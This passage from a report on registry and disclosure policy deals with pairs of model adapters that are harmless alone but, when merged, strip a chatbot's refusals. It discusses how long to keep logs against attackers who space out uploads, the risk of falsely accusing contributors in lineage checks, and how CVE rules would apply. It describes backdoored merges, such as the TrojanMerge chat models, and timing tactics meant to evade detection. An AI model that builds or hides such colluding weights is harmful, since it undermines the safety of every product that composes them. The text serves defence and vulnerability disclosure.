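The same records can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Download logs might reveal a company's unreleased product. Login records could expose a contributor who publishes under a pseudonym because of a hostile government or employer. Anyone who steals the records or obtains them by court order learns these things too.

A short retention period reduces that risk but also helps patient attackers. If an attacker uploads one adapter in January and the other in June, a registry that deletes login records after 90 days will no longer have the January logins by June. Keeping them for a year would cover this case. A reasonable compromise is to keep file history for many years and login and download records for about a year, in separate storage that staff can open only for a specific incident or a legal order.

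Registries should also look for suspicious links only between accounts that other evidence has already connected, such as those of the contributors of an adapter pair that failed. Ten thousand accounts, like ten thousand adapters, form 49,995,000 pairs. If one unrelated pair in 100,000 shared a login address by chance, perhaps because both people used the same university network or VPN, a search of all the accounts would link about 500 innocent pairs.

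Lineage checks carry a similar risk. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake their tool could make. The tool flags a declared parent only if the weights strongly contradict an explicit claim, and never treats a blank field as a false statement. It reports probabilities between 0.50 and 0.90 as inconclusive and describes a positive result as "statistically consistent with derivation" from a named model.

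These are good rules for a registry to adopt, but the tool isn't reliable enough for automatic accusations. It made no false matches in 107 wrong pairings, but that is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.8%. In one case, it identified the right parent but labelled a lightly fine-tuned model a quantized copy, which would be unfair to publish. Contributors should therefore have a chance to respond before a registry publishes a result.

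### Which product gets the CVE identifier

People who find a harmful pair also need a way to report it that composers will notice. Vulnerabilities in ordinary software are usually reported under a CVE identifier, a number that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), many of which are software suppliers, assign these numbers. The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. It doesn't mention merged models, so applying it to a colluding pair requires some interpretation.

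The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. A chatbot's refusals might count as such a policy. A CNA may not base its decision on whether to assign an identifier solely on a product's use of AI. If it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign one.

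General-purpose malicious code doesn't qualify, but a product modified to be malicious may. The altered chat models in TrojanMerge fit that description well, but adapters that an attacker builds for an attack from the start fit it less clearly. The rules also exclude flaws created deliberately for research or teaching, so Ding's experimental pair probably wouldn't qualify.

A qualifying pair would get one identifier. Under the rules, conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination are one vulnerability, as when one programming error occurs only because of another. The record must name at least one affected product, and it should name as many components as readers need to tell the flaw from similar ones. The likely results are:

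| Situation | Product on the record |
|---|---|
| The adapters are public, but nobody has released a merge | Both adapters, with a description stating that the failure needs the two together |
| The clinic firm offers the composed model to the public | The chatbot, with both adapters named as the source of the flaw |
| Several public models contain the same pair | All of those models and both adapters, under one shared identifier |
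| A company uses the merge only internally | Both adapters, because products that were never public should not get identifiers |

The third row assumes that a CNA treats shared weights as shared code. A different rule covers products that only use another product's functions. If there is a safe way to use those functions, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier. A contributor could argue that the pair is safe at half strength, so each composer that chose full strength created a separate flaw. The shared identifier seems more sensible because every merged model contains the same two sets of changes, and one warning would reach all the composers.

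Contributors might also argue that merging is the user's choice of settings. Under the rules, well-documented or commonly understood changes to a product's default settings should not count as vulnerabilities. This defence would be fair if the model card had warned against the combination, but it is weak if nobody knew that the two adapters were dangerous together.

If the supplier of the affected product is a CNA, it normally gets the first chance to assign the number. If the clinic firm were a CNA and treated the adapters as upstream dependencies, it would have to notify their contributors and defer to any who were CNAs. Hobbyists almost certainly aren't CNAs, so another organisation would have to assign the number. For a publicly disclosed flaw, the responsible CNA has 72 hours to respond. If it declines or doesn't respond, the organisation that oversees it must decide whether a vulnerability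 exists and, if so, have another CNA assign a number.

Some AI companies would resist giving such a pair an identifier. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most attacks exploit a model's normal behaviour, so the fault lies in the surrounding software. On that view, a CVE number would only repeat that all models have such weaknesses. OpenAI's (2025) policy for its own products excludes jailbreaks and other unsafe model behaviour. If other CNAs did the same, a pair that only removed refusals might not get a number.

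NVIDIA's argument is convincing for a jailbreak that works on most models, but much less so for a colluding pair. That failure comes from combining two particular files, and a composer can avoid it by not using them together, so an identifier would be useful. NVIDIA accepts that deliberately backdoored weights may deserve one. But investigators may never learn whether a colluding pair was created deliberately, and composers need the warning either way.

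A CVE record lists affected products and doesn't assign blame, though readers may still think badly of a contributor whose adapter it lists. The CVE Program lets anyone dispute a record, and a CNA that marks it as disputed must explain why. The CNA can correct the record if, for example, new tests show that one of the adapters was not needed for the failure.
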